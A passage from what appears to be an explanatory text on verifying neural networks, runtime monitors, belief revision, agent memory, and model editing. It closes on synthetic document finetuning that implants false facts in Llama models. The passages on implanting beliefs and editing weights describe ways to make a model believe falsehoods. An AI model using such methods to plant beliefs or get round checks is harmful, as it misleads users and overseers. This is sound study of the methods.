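The faulty probe from earlier was fitted to photographs in which the unlocked doors were better lit. Its score was 2 × (x1 − 1). The activation for the locked door in bright light is (1.6, 2.8), and with noise of 0.2 around it, the score lies in [0.8, 1.6]. The inspector can therefore prove that the probe outputs "unlocked" for every activation in that region, even though the door is locked.

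A better probe would make this mistake less often, but its accuracy would still be measured on a sample. If it is right about 990 of 1,000 photographs, it will probably be right about most similar photographs, but it could still be wrong about every door with frosted glass. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the robot uses the information the probe reads. The inspector could separately prove that the robot always stops when the probe's score is negative. That would be useful, but the 1,000 photographs would still be the only evidence that the score tracks whether the door is locked.

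### Proofs that use an explanation of the network

Someone who understands how a network works may be able to prove something about it with much less computation. In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tested this on small transformers trained to output the largest number in a short list. If a list has four numbers, each with 64 possible values, there are 64⁴ possible lists, about 16.8 million. A brute-force proof runs the network on all of them and counts the correct answers.

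The researchers studied the weights and found that the network gives more attention to larger numbers, then copies the number that receives the most. A proof can follow this explanation by bounding how much attention a smaller number can draw away from the largest one, then checking that the remaining attention is enough for the network to give the right answer. The proof has to examine 4,096 pairs or 262,144 triples of numbers instead of whole lists, and it guarantees a minimum accuracy for the network.

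Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies across 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs generally required more understanding of the network, and explanations that matched the network more faithfully gave tighter guarantees. A proof's length and tightness therefore test the explanation behind it, because an inspector can't use a mistaken account of the mechanism to get a short proof of high accuracy.

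The parts of the weights that the explanation leaves out make the proof difficult. They look like noise and probably cancel in practice, but a proof has to assume the worst about them unless someone can show that they cancel. These worst cases add up from step to step, as the slack did in the interval bounds. Later work has extended the method to networks that do modular arithmetic or combine permutations. For permutations of five objects, Wilson Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time that brute force takes.

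These are toy tasks with a known right answer for every input. The guarantee is also an average over all inputs, so a network with a proven accuracy of 95% may still fail on the same 5% every time. For the robot, someone would have to specify the correct answer for every camera image, which is the problem the builder started with.

### Statistical guarantees

A builder who can't check every case can test a sample of them. If the robot makes 3,000 independent trips without meeting a locked door, the builder can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about one in a thousand (3/3,000). Showing that the rate is below one in a million, at the same confidence, would take about three million trips without a failure.

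A related method called conformal prediction gives bounds for individual cases. Suppose an inspector approximates the robot's activations with a formula, measures the error on 99 images, and finds that the largest is 0.3. If the next image comes from the same source, each of the 100 images is equally likely to have the largest error, so the chance that the new error exceeds 0.3 is at most 1 in 100. This chance takes into account the random draw of the first 99 images as well as the new one. The method needs no access to the weights and works for a network of any size.

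Both calculations assume that future cases resemble the sample, so they no longer apply if the hospital opens a new wing or someone deliberately looks for an image that fools the robot. Results from the 2025 competition illustrate the second danger. A tool called SobolBox samples points in a region, refines the most promising ones and reports the property as true if it finds no failure. Its developer describes these reports as "high-confidence but unsound". On the chatbot and medical boxes, it reported 795 as safe, whereas α,β-CROWN proved only 433 and found counterexamples for all the others. Some counterexamples were borderline and depended on rounding, but random sampling is still a poor way to find rare failures in 30 dimensions.

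### Networks made of formulas

Another approach is to train a network that is easier to verify in the first place. In a formula neural network, the first layer turns the input into true-or-false conditions. Each hidden unit then computes the AND or the OR of some of them, and training determines which ones. The last layer adds up the results with weights to give each action a score, and the agent takes the available action with the highest score. For the delivery robot, one score might be

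go to door 3 = 3 × (door 3 unlocked AND delivery waiting) − 2 × (corridor blocked OR battery low)

A person can read this, and a general-purpose logic solver can reason about it.

Putrich, Bauerschmidt and colleagues, in *Formula Neural Networks as Action Policies in Safety-Critical Planning*, tried this on 26 planning tasks, such as stacking blocks or driving a truck along an icy road. The formula networks learned by imitating ordinary networks already trained on the tasks. Some learned only which action the ordinary network chose, while others learned the value it gave to every action. The researchers then tried to prove that each network never reaches an unsafe state before its goal.

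| Type of network | Tasks on which verification finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | 5 of 26 |
| Formula networks that learned the chosen action | 12 of 26 |
| Formula networks that learned the values | 16 of 26 |

The largest reduction in time was from 22,528 seconds to 43. However, most of the checks that finished found the formula network unsafe. Only four of the formula networks that had learned the values were proved safe, the same number as for the ordinary networks. One of the four had an unsafe teacher, so imitation can occasionally remove a fault.

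The networks that learned the chosen action generally reached the goal about as often as their teachers, but they were less often provably safe than those that learned the values. On several tasks, the networks that learned the values reached the goal far less often, by as much as 70 percentage points. Safety does not require reaching the goal, so a truck that drives back and forth forever would count as safe. To compare verification times, Putrich and colleagues selected the formula network with the best verification result on each task and considered its success at the task only afterwards. They also used different solvers for the ordinary and formula networks, which may account for some of the difference in speed.

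When Putrich and colleagues took the true-or-false conditions from the written rules of each task, instead of creating one for every value of every variable, the learned formulas shrank to about a fifth of their size and many more checks finished. They could do this because the tasks came with rules and exact values for every variable. But the delivery robot would first have to work out from a camera image whether "door 3 unlocked" is true, and an ordinary network would probably do that.

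### A checker around the network

The builder can also leave the network unverified and use a runtime monitor to check what it asks for. Suppose the network requests a speed, and a short program reduces the request if the robot couldn't otherwise stop in time. With a distance of d metres to the nearest obstacle and brakes that slow the robot by a metres per second every second, the highest safe speed is

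v = √(2 × a × d)

If a is 0.5 and d is 0.64, this gives 0.8 metres per second. A full proof would also allow for the delay before the brakes act. It would cover any network, including one an attacker had swapped in, because it depends only on the checker, the distance sensor and the brakes.

The checker can do this because it measures distance directly. A checker for locked doors would still depend on the network's beliefs about locks. Zheng and colleagues recommend assume-guarantee reasoning to keep track of such dependencies. Here the builder would prove that the robot never drives at a locked door if its beliefs about locks are correct, and would then look for separate evidence that they are. That evidence will usually be statistical. If the network is wrong about one lock in a thousand, the proof doesn't make the combined system more reliable than that, but it does show that any remaining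 failures of this kind must come from wrong beliefs about locks.

Zheng and colleagues also want the robot to monitor its assumptions while it works and to fall back on something simpler when those assumptions fail. It might slow down, stay within a smaller area, ask a person for help, or hand control to a cautious symbolic program.

### The dispute over guaranteed-safe AI

Some researchers hope to extend this kind of guarantee to very powerful systems. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The proof may concern only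 the system's outputs or a checker around it, so verification might not require decoding the system's activations. Dalrymple and colleagues think tests alone can't provide enough assurance when a failure could be catastrophic, because a test covers only the situations someone thought to try.

Critics mostly doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that engineers can describe a simple machine in controlled conditions accurately enough for a proof to hold in the physical world. But the threats that worry people most, such as an AI system that designs a pathogen, involve human bodies and societies, and no sufficiently accurate model of these exists. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the starting conditions in enough detail to use it.

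Advocates reply that a world model doesn't have to be exact. It can include probabilities, or allow for several possibilities where the facts are unknown, and the guarantee can be a limit on risk instead of a promise that nothing will go wrong. This answers part of the objection, but a guarantee is harder to prove when the model allows for more possibilities. As the model-checking example showed, if a porter may lock any door at any moment, the builder can't prove that the robot never meets a locked door without an assumption about porters, which may be false. The dispute is therefore about whether a model can allow for enough possibilities to be true and still let a useful system pass verification.

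Advocates also expect AI systems to do much of the work of writing models and proofs. There is some early support for this in the case of proofs. Developers using an AI coding agent took two months to produce Vibecheck, which finished a close second in the 2026 competition. They were helped by the competition's exact specifications and by the other tools, which could expose a wrong answer by producing a counterexample. A mistaken model of how porters behave has no such check until a porter does something the model ruled out. Zheng and colleagues favour more verification, but they consider a complete proof for a robot in an open environment infeasible for now and would rely on monitoring to catch cases where the world differs from the model.

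## Changing a belief in a symbolic store

A robot has to change some of its beliefs when it finds that they don't match the world. Suppose a nurse tells the delivery robot that it can't reach ward 5. Three of its beliefs together entail that it can: door 3 connects to the ward, door 3 is unlocked, and an unlocked connecting door makes a ward reachable. If the nurse is right, at least one of the three is false, but logic alone doesn't determine which.

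The choice affects what the robot does next. If it gives up its belief about the lock, it will also stop using door 3 to get anywhere else. If it gives up the connection, it will never try door 3 for ward 5 again, even after someone unlocks the door. If it gives up the rule, it can't conclude that any ward is reachable, so it stops delivering.

### The AGM account of rational change

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of how a rational agent should change its beliefs, now known by their initials as AGM. Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, trace its history. The theory represents an agent by a belief set K, which contains everything the agent believes and everything those beliefs entail. It defines three operations:

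- Expansion, K + A, adds A and whatever then follows, without checking for contradictions.
- Contraction, K − A, removes beliefs until the rest no longer entail A.
- Revision, K * A, adds A and keeps the result consistent.

Revision combines the other two, a relationship known as the Levi identity:

K * A = (K − ¬A) + A

Here A is the nurse's message that ward 5 is not reachable. The robot first removes enough beliefs that `reachable(ward5)` no longer follows, then adds the message.

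The guiding principle is minimal change, which means that the agent should give up as little as it can. AGM theory makes this precise by considering the largest subsets of the agent's beliefs that don't entail the unwanted one. As before, c3 and c4 are the two connections and u3 is the belief that door 3 is unlocked. Let r stand for the rule. The robot's four stored statements have three such subsets:

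- {c4, u3, r}
- {c3, c4, r}
- {c3, c4, u3}

An agent that keeps one of these subsets loses a single statement. An agent with no preference among them can keep only c4, the one statement all three share, so it loses the rule and everything it had stored about door 3. Between these extremes, a selection function picks the best subsets, and the agent keeps what they have in common. If the robot ranks rules and floor plans above a porter's two-hour-old note, it picks the second subset and gives up u3.

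AGM theory also lists postulates that any rational revision should satisfy. The six basic ones are, in words:

- **Closure:** The new belief set contains everything it entails.
- **Success:** It contains the new belief.
- **Inclusion:** It contains nothing beyond the old beliefs, the new one and their joint consequences.
- **Vacuity:** If the new belief doesn't contradict the old ones, the agent gives up nothing.
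- **Consistency:** The result is consistent unless the new belief contradicts itself.
- **Extensionality:** Two logically equivalent messages have the same effect.

Two supplementary postulates cover messages of the form "A and B". If B is consistent with the result of revising by A, then revising by "A and B" should give the same result as revising by A and then simply adding B.

The robot can give up any of the three statements and still satisfy the basic postulates. The preference for floor plans over old notes has to come from outside the postulates, and Almeida and Casals note that the theory contains little guidance on how to obtain such preferences from users, data or experts.

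### Where the theory fits real agents badly

A belief set is infinite because, if the robot believes that door 3 is unlocked, it also believes "door 3 is unlocked or X" for every statement X. Programs therefore work with belief bases, which are finite lists of explicit statements. Even then, exact revision can take an impractical amount of computation in the worst case.

A belief set also doesn't record the reasons for each belief. Two robots might both believe the three statements about door 3 and derive from them that ward 5 is reachable, but the second has also heard this from a nurse who had just walked in. Their belief sets are identical. If both learn that door 3 is locked, the first should probably stop believing that the ward is reachable and the second should probably keep believing it, but a method that takes only the belief set as input has to treat them alike.

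The postulates constrain a single revision but hardly constrain the one that follows. After accepting one message, the robot could start trusting porters over floor plans for no reason without violating any of the basic six. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed additional postulates for repeated change. One of them requires that if the robot learns "door 3 or door 4 is locked" and then "door 3 is locked", it ends up with the same beliefs as if it had heard only the second message.

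Other critics reject Success because it makes the agent accept whatever it hears last. A robot looking at an open door shouldn't believe a message that the door is shut. Many versions of revision now let the agent refuse new information or accept part of it.

The most disputed postulate is Recovery, which concerns contraction. It requires that if an agent gives up a belief and then regains it, the agent also regains every other belief it lost by giving it up. Suppose the robot believes that door 4 has an electronic lock, and therefore that it has a lock. A nurse casts doubt on whether the door has a lock, so the robot gives up both beliefs. A porter then mentions that the door has a keyhole. The robot should again believe that the door has a lock, but Recovery would also make it believe that the lock is electronic.

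Finally, AGM revision assumes that the old and new beliefs are about the same situation. Suppose a porter says he left one of doors 3 and 4 unlocked, and the robot then learns that door 3 is locked. If door 3 was already locked when he spoke, door 4 must be unlocked. But if someone has locked door 3 since then, door 3 may be the one he left unlocked, and the robot has learned nothing about door 4. Researchers call changing a belief because the world has changed an "update". Many of a delivery robot's false beliefs need an update because they were true when the robot formed them.

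### Recording the reasons

Before AGM, programmers had already built systems that kept the reasons. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a truth maintenance system, which stores a justification with each derived belief, listing the beliefs that support it. The system labels a belief "in" if the agent currently accepts it and "out" if not. If the robot also has a belief u4 that door 4 is unlocked, `reachable(ward5)` has two justifications:

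- c3, u3 and r
- c4, u4 and r

When the robot finds door 3 locked, the system labels u3 "out" and looks up which beliefs have u3 in a justification. It finds `reachable(ward5)` and checks whether another justification is still complete. If u4 is in, the belief stays in, now justified by door 4. Otherwise the system labels the belief "out" and repeats the check for whatever depended on it, such as a promise to deliver insulin by ten o'clock. It does not check beliefs about the kitchen or the lifts, because no chain of justifications leads to them from u3.

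The system must not let beliefs support each other in a circle. Suppose wards 5 and 6 adjoin, and the robot has recorded that each is reachable through the other. If every outside door is then locked, each belief still has a justification whose members are all "in". Doyle's system therefore requires each belief to have a chain of support that starts from beliefs outside the circle.

Justifications also help when the robot learns of a contradiction without being told its cause. When the nurse reports that ward 5 can't be reached, the system traces `reachable(ward5)` back to c3, u3 and r, the same three statements as before, and looks for the error among them. Simpler programs undid their most recent assumption first, even though it might be unrelated to the contradiction. The builder still has to supply a preference among the three statements.

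Johan de Kleer's assumption-based version, from 1986, tracks several possible situations at once. It labels each belief with the smallest sets of assumptions that would support it. If the connections and the rule are fixed, the label for `reachable(ward5)` is {u3}, {u4}. To see what would happen if door 3 were locked, the robot deletes the sets that contain u3. {u4} remains, so the robot doesn't need to derive the belief again. But the labels can become huge. The route with 20 junctions and two doors at each, which had about a million proofs, would need a label with about a million sets.

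Almeida and Casals point out that most of these early systems ran only on toy problems. Exceptions include two programs for diagnosing faults, DART and GDE.

### Outdated memories in current agents

Language-model agents that keep notes for months face the same old problem. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) identifies the difficulty as "implicit conflict", in which a later observation makes a memory invalid without contradicting it outright. For example, the delivery robot might have the memory "use door 3 for ward 5" and later receive the message "Builders are replacing the frame of door 3 this week", which suggests that the door is closed but doesn't say so.

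Their benchmark has 400 such scenarios with three questions each. The first kind of question tests whether the agent knows that the old belief is out of date. The second is worded as if the old belief were still true ("What time will you go through door 3?") and tests whether the agent objects. The third asks for something that depends on the new situation, such as a delivery plan, without mentioning the change. The best system answered 55.2% correctly. According to the project's repository, *STALE and CUP-Mem*, this figure is an average across the three kinds of question and two types of conflict. It dates from May 2026, so it doesn't cover later models.

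Agents that recognised that a memory was outdated often failed to act on the new one. They had particular trouble when a change in one fact should have undermined others, which is the case truth maintenance was designed for. Chao and colleagues built a prototype, CUPMem, that checks for conflicts when it writes a new memory, and they report that this helped substantially.

### A memory that claims to satisfy AGM

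*Graph-Native Cognitive Memory for AI Agents* (Park, 2026) applies AGM theory directly to an agent's memory. To revise a belief, the system, Kumiho, stores a new version, links it to the version it replaces, and moves a tag that marks the current version. It never overwrites anything. Park's company offers Kumiho as a cloud service, so Park has a commercial interest in the claims about it.

Park claims to prove that Kumiho satisfies two postulates that Sven Ove Hansson designed for belief bases and every basic postulate except Closure, which a finite store can't satisfy. Kumiho violates Recovery by design, since an operator can restore an old version by moving the tag back. Park leaves open whether Kumiho satisfies the two supplementary postulates.

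The proofs have gaps that matter for the robot. Park's argument for Consistency treats different triples as logically independent, so no triple can contradict another. Then "door3, lockState, locked" is consistent with "door3, lockState, unlocked", and Vacuity requires the robot to keep the old triple when it adds the new one. Kumiho drops the old triple, which is sensible but violates Vacuity. If the two triples contradict each other, Vacuity no longer applies, but the argument for Consistency fails because the old triple may also be stored under another item.

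One of Hansson's postulates, Relevance, allows contraction to remove a belief only if it helps to entail the one the agent is giving up. Kumiho can remove a belief merely because it was stored in the same version. Park concedes in the proof that such a belief needn't help to entail anything, and counts being stored together as enough, which is a weaker condition than Hansson's. The problem disappears if each item stores a single belief, which the system supports.

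Contraction also removes only versions that explicitly contain the target belief. If c3, u3 and r are in separate items, removing `reachable(ward5)` from Kumiho leaves all three in place, so a reasoner can immediately derive the belief again. Park accepts this to avoid searching the consequences of everything in memory.

Park reports that Kumiho passed all 49 of its automated tests for the postulates. The results are evidence that the software follows its definitions, but if a definition doesn't meet a postulate, passing the tests doesn't change that. The formal guarantees also apply only after a language model has turned a sentence into a triple. If the model files one message under "door 3" and the next message about the same door under "north entrance", the second won't replace the first.

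Kumiho can also follow recorded dependencies from a changed belief and list the conclusions that may need rechecking. The agent decides what to do about each one.

### Propagating a change along given links

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, go a step further and change the status of dependent memories automatically. They describe their system as a truth maintenance system for memories written in natural language. Instead of "in" and "out", it uses four states. If the robot learns that door 3 is now locked, its memories might change as follows:

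| Memory | New state |
|---|---|
| Door 3 is unlocked | superseded |
| Ward 5 is reachable through door 3 | needs verification |
| Decision to deliver insulin through door 3 | historical only |
| Door 6 is unlocked | active |

The note about door 6 remains active, although it closely resembles the note about door 3. A system that withdrew memories by embedding similarity might have withdrawn the door 6 note too.

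Wang and colleagues tested PACMI on 100 cases, each with six memories, one piece of new evidence and three questions. The questions were about the present, about the past, or based on the false assumption that the old fact still held. PACMI answered 99% of the 300 questions correctly, and the best alternative answered 90%. The whole difference came from the questions based on the false assumption, of which PACMI answered 97% correctly and the alternative 71%.

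One of the alternatives had a language model rewrite memories in place. It answered every question about the present correctly but only 42% of those about the past, because it had erased the answers. A hospital that wants to know why the robot went to door 3 at eight o'clock needs the old note. A superseded belief should therefore stay in the store with its status changed, although this makes the store grow.

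It is less clear that propagation itself improved the answers. Without it, errors rose from 3 to 11, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057). PACMI has a separate step that checks whether a question assumes something outdated and, if so, adds a correction to the prompt. Removing that step reduced overall accuracy from 99% to 83%. Propagation had little opportunity to help in this test because each case had only six memories and the system retrieved five entries for every question, so the model that wrote the answer usually saw the new evidence anyway.

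Wang and colleagues supplied the dependency links by hand. PACMI marked every dependent memory correctly, but the benchmark's correct marks follow mechanically from those links, so the result confirms only that the program follows them as intended. None of the alternatives had the links. PACMI also made 400 extra language model calls over the whole test, while no alternative made more than 100.

### Guessing the links

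*A State Change Is Local, Its Consequences Are Not* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), another paper with the same lead author, addresses the missing part with StateGraph, a system that infers the links from an agent's conversations and actions. StateGraph first collects pairs of memories that might be connected, using clues such as a shared subject, words like "because", or a record that a tool used one memory to produce another. A language model then answers a counterfactual question about each pair. For the robot, the question might be whether ward 5 would still be reachable if door 3 were no longer unlocked and all the other evidence stayed the same.

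If the answer is no, the dependency is strict. If the answer is uncertain, or other evidence would still support the conclusion, the dependency is weak. When a fact changes, StateGraph withdraws a strictly dependent belief only if it finds no other current support, as Doyle's system would. It flags a weakly dependent belief as uncertain and does not carry the change further along that path.

The researchers wrote the 50 test cases themselves. They measured how well each system identified the beliefs it should withdraw, using F1, which penalises both missed beliefs and false alarms. Depth is the number of links between the changed fact and the affected belief.

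| System | Depth 1 (15 cases) | Depth 2 (15 cases) | Depth 3 or more (10 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGraph | 82.7% | 79.3% | 75.1% |
| CUPMem | 75.8% | 62.9% | 49.1% |
| CUPMem with propagation added | 79.2% | 70.4% | 61.7% |

StateGraph's lead over CUPMem grew from 6.9 points at depth 1 to 26.0 points at depth 3 or more. Switching off propagation inside StateGraph lowered its score on the deepest cases from 75.1% to 17.9%. Removing the counterfactual question raised the rate of wrongly withdrawn beliefs from 5.2% to 19.0%.

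These figures are early evidence from a small test. The deepest group has only ten cases, and the researchers used their own reimplementation of CUPMem. They ran no significance tests and didn't record how many runs they pooled. On the STALE benchmark, whose cases someone else wrote, StateGraph scored 52.0% and CUPMem 51.7%.

StateGraph also recovered only some of the links. The first stage proposed 62.5% of the true links, and the final set had an F1 score of 61.7%. It could still score higher than that at withdrawing beliefs, because some links lead to beliefs that should stay in place regardless. Wang and colleagues add that a single language model proposes the links, checks them and judges whether a belief has other support, so it may repeat the same mistake at every stage.

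### What the guarantee depends on

If the recorded justifications are complete and correct, a program can follow them to find every belief that has lost its support and leave the others unchanged. *Grounded Continuation* (2026) does this for conversations. Given the true dependencies, its checker found every affected belief in two experiments, including those affected only indirectly, which a one-step search misses. Each query took less than a microsecond in conversations of up to 2,000 turns.

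The guarantee covers whether a belief has support, not whether it is true. If someone has wedged open a third door that the robot doesn't know about, the robot will correctly withdraw `reachable(ward5)` for lack of support, even though the ward can still be reached.

The guarantee no longer holds once a language model has to guess the links. If the model misses a link, the robot keeps relying on a belief that has lost its basis, and if it invents one, the robot gives up a sound belief. Small error rates add up over long chains. A model that finds each link with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others, has a 59% chance of finding all the links in a five-link chain.

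Some systems reduce these errors by dividing the work. *TRACE* (2026) describes a design in which a scan proposes many possible conflicts and a verifier checks each one against the original observations. For example, a later conversation about trains shouldn't cancel a travel itinerary, but a change of destination may invalidate a recommendation made for the old destination. Both stages rely on a model's judgement, so the design isn't guaranteed to find every dependency. Tether, the system in *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (2026), uses a model to extract justifications from dialogue, but the model is shown only part of the memory store, so Tether can't record a dependency on a note outside that part.

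A builder might hope to avoid guessing by logging whatever the language model read before it reached a conclusion. *MemShift* (2026) warns that such a log only approximates the true dependencies. It would include notes that the model was given and ignored, and leave out anything the model had learned in training. (Weights carry no record of justifications, so someone who edits a fact there has no links to follow.)

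A builder also cannot count on a language model to reach the same conclusion when door 3 is unlocked again, because the model interprets its notes from scratch each time.

The robot's reasoner can record an exact justification whenever it applies a rule, so a builder needs to guess links only for conclusions that a language model drew. It makes sense for the robot to withdraw a belief automatically when a recorded justification fails, but to use a guessed link only as a reason to check, for instance by looking at the door or asking a nurse before it sets off.

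## Changing a belief stored in a network's weights

Suppose builders rearrange the hospital so that door 3, which used to lead to ward 5, now leads to ward 6. In the delivery robot's knowledge graph, someone replaces one triple, and the reasoner updates the conclusions that depend on it. But the robot's language model may also have learned the old layout in training, and its weights contain no line of text to replace. The hospital could train the model further or use model editing, which changes a few weights directly so that the model gives the new answer.

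### A layer as a store of keys and values

Kevin Meng and colleagues published the best-known editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), in 2022. Each layer of a transformer contains a step that multiplies a vector by a table of weights, W. ROME treats this table as a memory. The vector that goes in is a key k, which stands for a subject such as door 3. The vector that comes out is a value v, which carries what the model recalls about that subject:

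v = Wk

An edit takes four steps:

1. Choose a layer. Meng and colleagues scrambled the subject's name in the input, then restored the activations one at a time to see which ones brought the right answer back. Middle layers mattered most, at the last token of the name.
2. Find the key. Run the name through the model after several different opening phrases and average the vectors that reach W at the name's last token.
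3. Find a new value v*. Adjust v little by little until the model completes "Door 3 leads to" with "ward 6".
4. Change W so that k now produces v*.

The first step has less support than it seems to. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues found that the layer where this kind of tracing locates a fact barely predicts which layer is best to edit.

For the last step, the new table is

W′ = W + (v* − v)uᵀ / (u · k)

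where u is a vector that the editor chooses. The added table has rank one, meaning that every row is a multiple of the single row uᵀ. Multiplying W′ by k gives v + (v* − v), which is v*, as required. For any other key x, the output moves by

(v* − v) × (u · x) / (u · k)

so the side effects of an edit depend on how much u overlaps with other keys.

Suppose door 3 has the key (1, 0) and door 4 has the key (0.6, 0.8). In each value, the first number is the strength of "ward 5" and the second is the strength of "ward 6". If W has rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), both doors produce (1, 0), which means ward 5. The editor wants door 3 to produce (0, 1), which means ward 6. With the simplest choice, u = k, the edited W has rows (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). Door 3 now produces (0, 1), but door 4 produces (0.4, 0.6). Since 0.6 is larger than 0.4, the model places door 4 at ward 6 as well.

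ROME reduces this damage by setting u = C⁻¹k, where C summarises the keys in a large sample of text. This turns u away from directions that many other keys use. For a single edit, AlphaEdit (2024) uses u = Pk, if we leave out a term that keeps the change small. P removes the entire component of k along the protected keys. If AlphaEdit protects door 4, Pk is (0.64, −0.48) and the new table has rows (0, 1.25) and (1, −0.75). Door 3 gives (0, 1) and door 4 still gives (1, 0).

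Protection is exact here because there is only one other key. A real layer has thousands of directions but stores far more facts, so AlphaEdit protects only the directions that a sample of keys uses heavily.

In *SUIT*, Park, Kim and Jo (2025) attribute part of the remaining damage to features that keys share. The key for "Chrome", for example, may include features common to all proper nouns, and an edit that acts through those features will also affect other names. SUIT estimates the shared part from 10,000 subjects and subtracts it from the key. It also restricts the change in the value to two directions, one that mainly promotes the new answer and one that mainly suppresses the old.

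### Four checks on an edit

After editing door 3, the hospital should ask the model four kinds of question:

1. The target: does "Door 3 leads to" produce "ward 6"?
2. Paraphrases: which ward is behind door 3?
3. Consequences: which door should a visitor to ward 6 use?
4. Unrelated facts: does door 4 still lead to ward 5?

Park and colleagues ran the first, second and fourth tests on the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 after making 1,000 edits in batches of 100. The editing methods they used included MEMIT, a successor to ROME that edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

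| Method | Target answer | Paraphrases | Unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

The "unrelated" facts were deliberately chosen to be close to the edited one. Their subjects had the same answer as the edited subject did before the edit, as door 4 did with door 3. On questions about these facts, about 81% of AlphaEdit's effect in the first edited layer came through the shared part of the keys, compared with 2% of SUIT's.

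The scores in the last column also depend heavily on the scoring criterion. Park and colleagues required the model to write the correct answer. An older criterion requires only that the model give the correct answer a higher probability than the answer the edit introduced. Under the older criterion, AlphaEdit's score rises from 31.0% to 72.7% and SUIT's from 74.2% to 84.4%. A model that says door 4 leads to the canteen can still pass, as long as it gives ward 5 a higher probability than ward 6.

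### Why consequences don't follow

Changes that ought to follow from an edit are called ripple effects. Roi Cohen and colleagues built a benchmark for them, RippleEdits, in 2023. Park and colleagues used it to test 100 single edits about well-known subjects. These are four of its six measures, with examples for the robot:

| Measure | Example after the edit | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
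| Another name for the subject | Where does the north entrance (door 3) lead? | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Logical generalization | Which door leads to ward 6? | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| A further fact about the new answer | Who runs the ward behind door 3? | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| The subject reached through another fact | Which ward is behind the door next to the lift? | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

MEMIT failed most questions that merely used another name, so its low scores elsewhere may partly reflect failed edits. AlphaEdit and SUIT passed all of those questions but failed about three-quarters of the logical ones. With only 100 edits, the gap between 0.21 and 0.26 could easily be due to chance. Park and colleagues cite these results as evidence that SUIT can maintain logical consistency, but a score of 0.26 is weak support for that claim.

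Much of this follows from the update formula, which contains one key and one change of value but none of the justifications that a truth maintenance system would follow. When someone asks which door leads to ward 6, the model looks up "ward 6", which has its own key. If that key doesn't overlap with u, the edited table returns the same value as before. For the same reason, the edit can leave unchanged a sentence the model learned separately, such as "Visitors to ward 5 should use door 3".

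A consequence of an edited fact changes if the model works it out when asked and uses the edited key to do so. To name the person who runs the ward behind door 3, the model can retrieve "ward 6" and then look up who runs it. If the question instead refers to "the door next to the lift", the model must first work out that this is door 3, and by then the computation may have passed the edited layers. Zhuoran Zhang and colleagues found evidence for this explanation in multi-step questions, where models tended to retrieve facts about subjects the question didn't name from deeper layers than the usual methods edit. Editing those layers as well improved the answers.

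Moteu Ngoli, Kouagou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules*, tried to generate tests of consequences automatically. They collected triples about the subjects of existing benchmark questions, used the program AMIE3 to find rules in those triples, and had a language model write questions from the rules. They report gaps of up to 24 F1 points between direct and entailed facts. F1 here measures the word overlap between an answer and the expected one, on a scale from 0 to 100.

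Constrained fine-tuning of GPT-2 large showed the largest gap, scoring 24.58 on direct facts and 0.45 on entailed ones. ROME on the same model fell only from 10.23 to 6.08. All the models were versions of GPT-2, which dates from 2019, and a direct score of 10 or even 25 suggests that most edits failed, so they couldn't have changed the model's answers about entailed facts. A third method, Knowledge Neurons, scored 1.34 on direct facts and 14.26 on entailed ones. Moteu Ngoli and colleagues read this as a sign of good generalization, but it's more likely that the model could answer some of the questions without the edit.

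Some of the rules aren't entailments either. Under one rule, a man's nationality follows from his wife's citizenship, so after an edit that makes the actress Valerie Hobson Australian, the model should say that her husband is Australian too. Couples often share a nationality, but a model that left his unchanged would have made no logical mistake. The benchmark supports the general finding that edits don't spread, but its figures don't reliably show how current models behave.

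One way to fix the problem is to work out the consequences of an edit outside the edited weights. RULE-KE, from 2024, uses logical rules to find related facts that should change and edits those too. MeLLo keeps the new facts in an external memory, breaks a question into steps, and checks each step against the memory. Another approach is to train the model on text that already contains many of the consequences.

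### Training on documents about a false world

In synthetic document finetuning, a language model generates thousands of documents that treat a chosen claim as true, and the developer trains another model on them. For door 3, these might be visitor guides, maintenance reports and staff emails about the new layout. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared this method with prompting and AlphaEdit in *Believe It or Not*. They used false claims because a model that had already learned a claim would pass the tests even if the method had no effect.

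They define belief depth by three properties. A deep belief is general, so the model uses it in tasks only indirectly related to it. It is robust, so it persists when the model scrutinizes it or people argue against it. The model also represents it internally much as it represents the knowledge it already had.

The main experiments implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The facts fell into four groups:

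- blatant falsehoods, such as gravity following an inverse cube law
- subtle technical errors, such as Roman concrete healing itself by absorbing methane
- false versions of events from before the end of the model's training data
- false versions of events from after it

For each fact, Slocum and colleagues wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. A language model used this description to generate 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, for roughly $80. They mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages so that the trained model wouldn't bring up the fact everywhere. For prompting, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 20 persuasive system prompts and kept the best one. For AlphaEdit, they split the description into single-sentence edits.

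One test of generality was to teach a model a false fact, for example that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, and then ask it to program a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Models that were given the false fact in a prompt or trained on documents about it generally used it in these tasks, while models edited with AlphaEdit mostly didn't. A model trained to believe in an inverse cube law of gravity even changed its estimate of astronomers' chances of finding planets around other stars.

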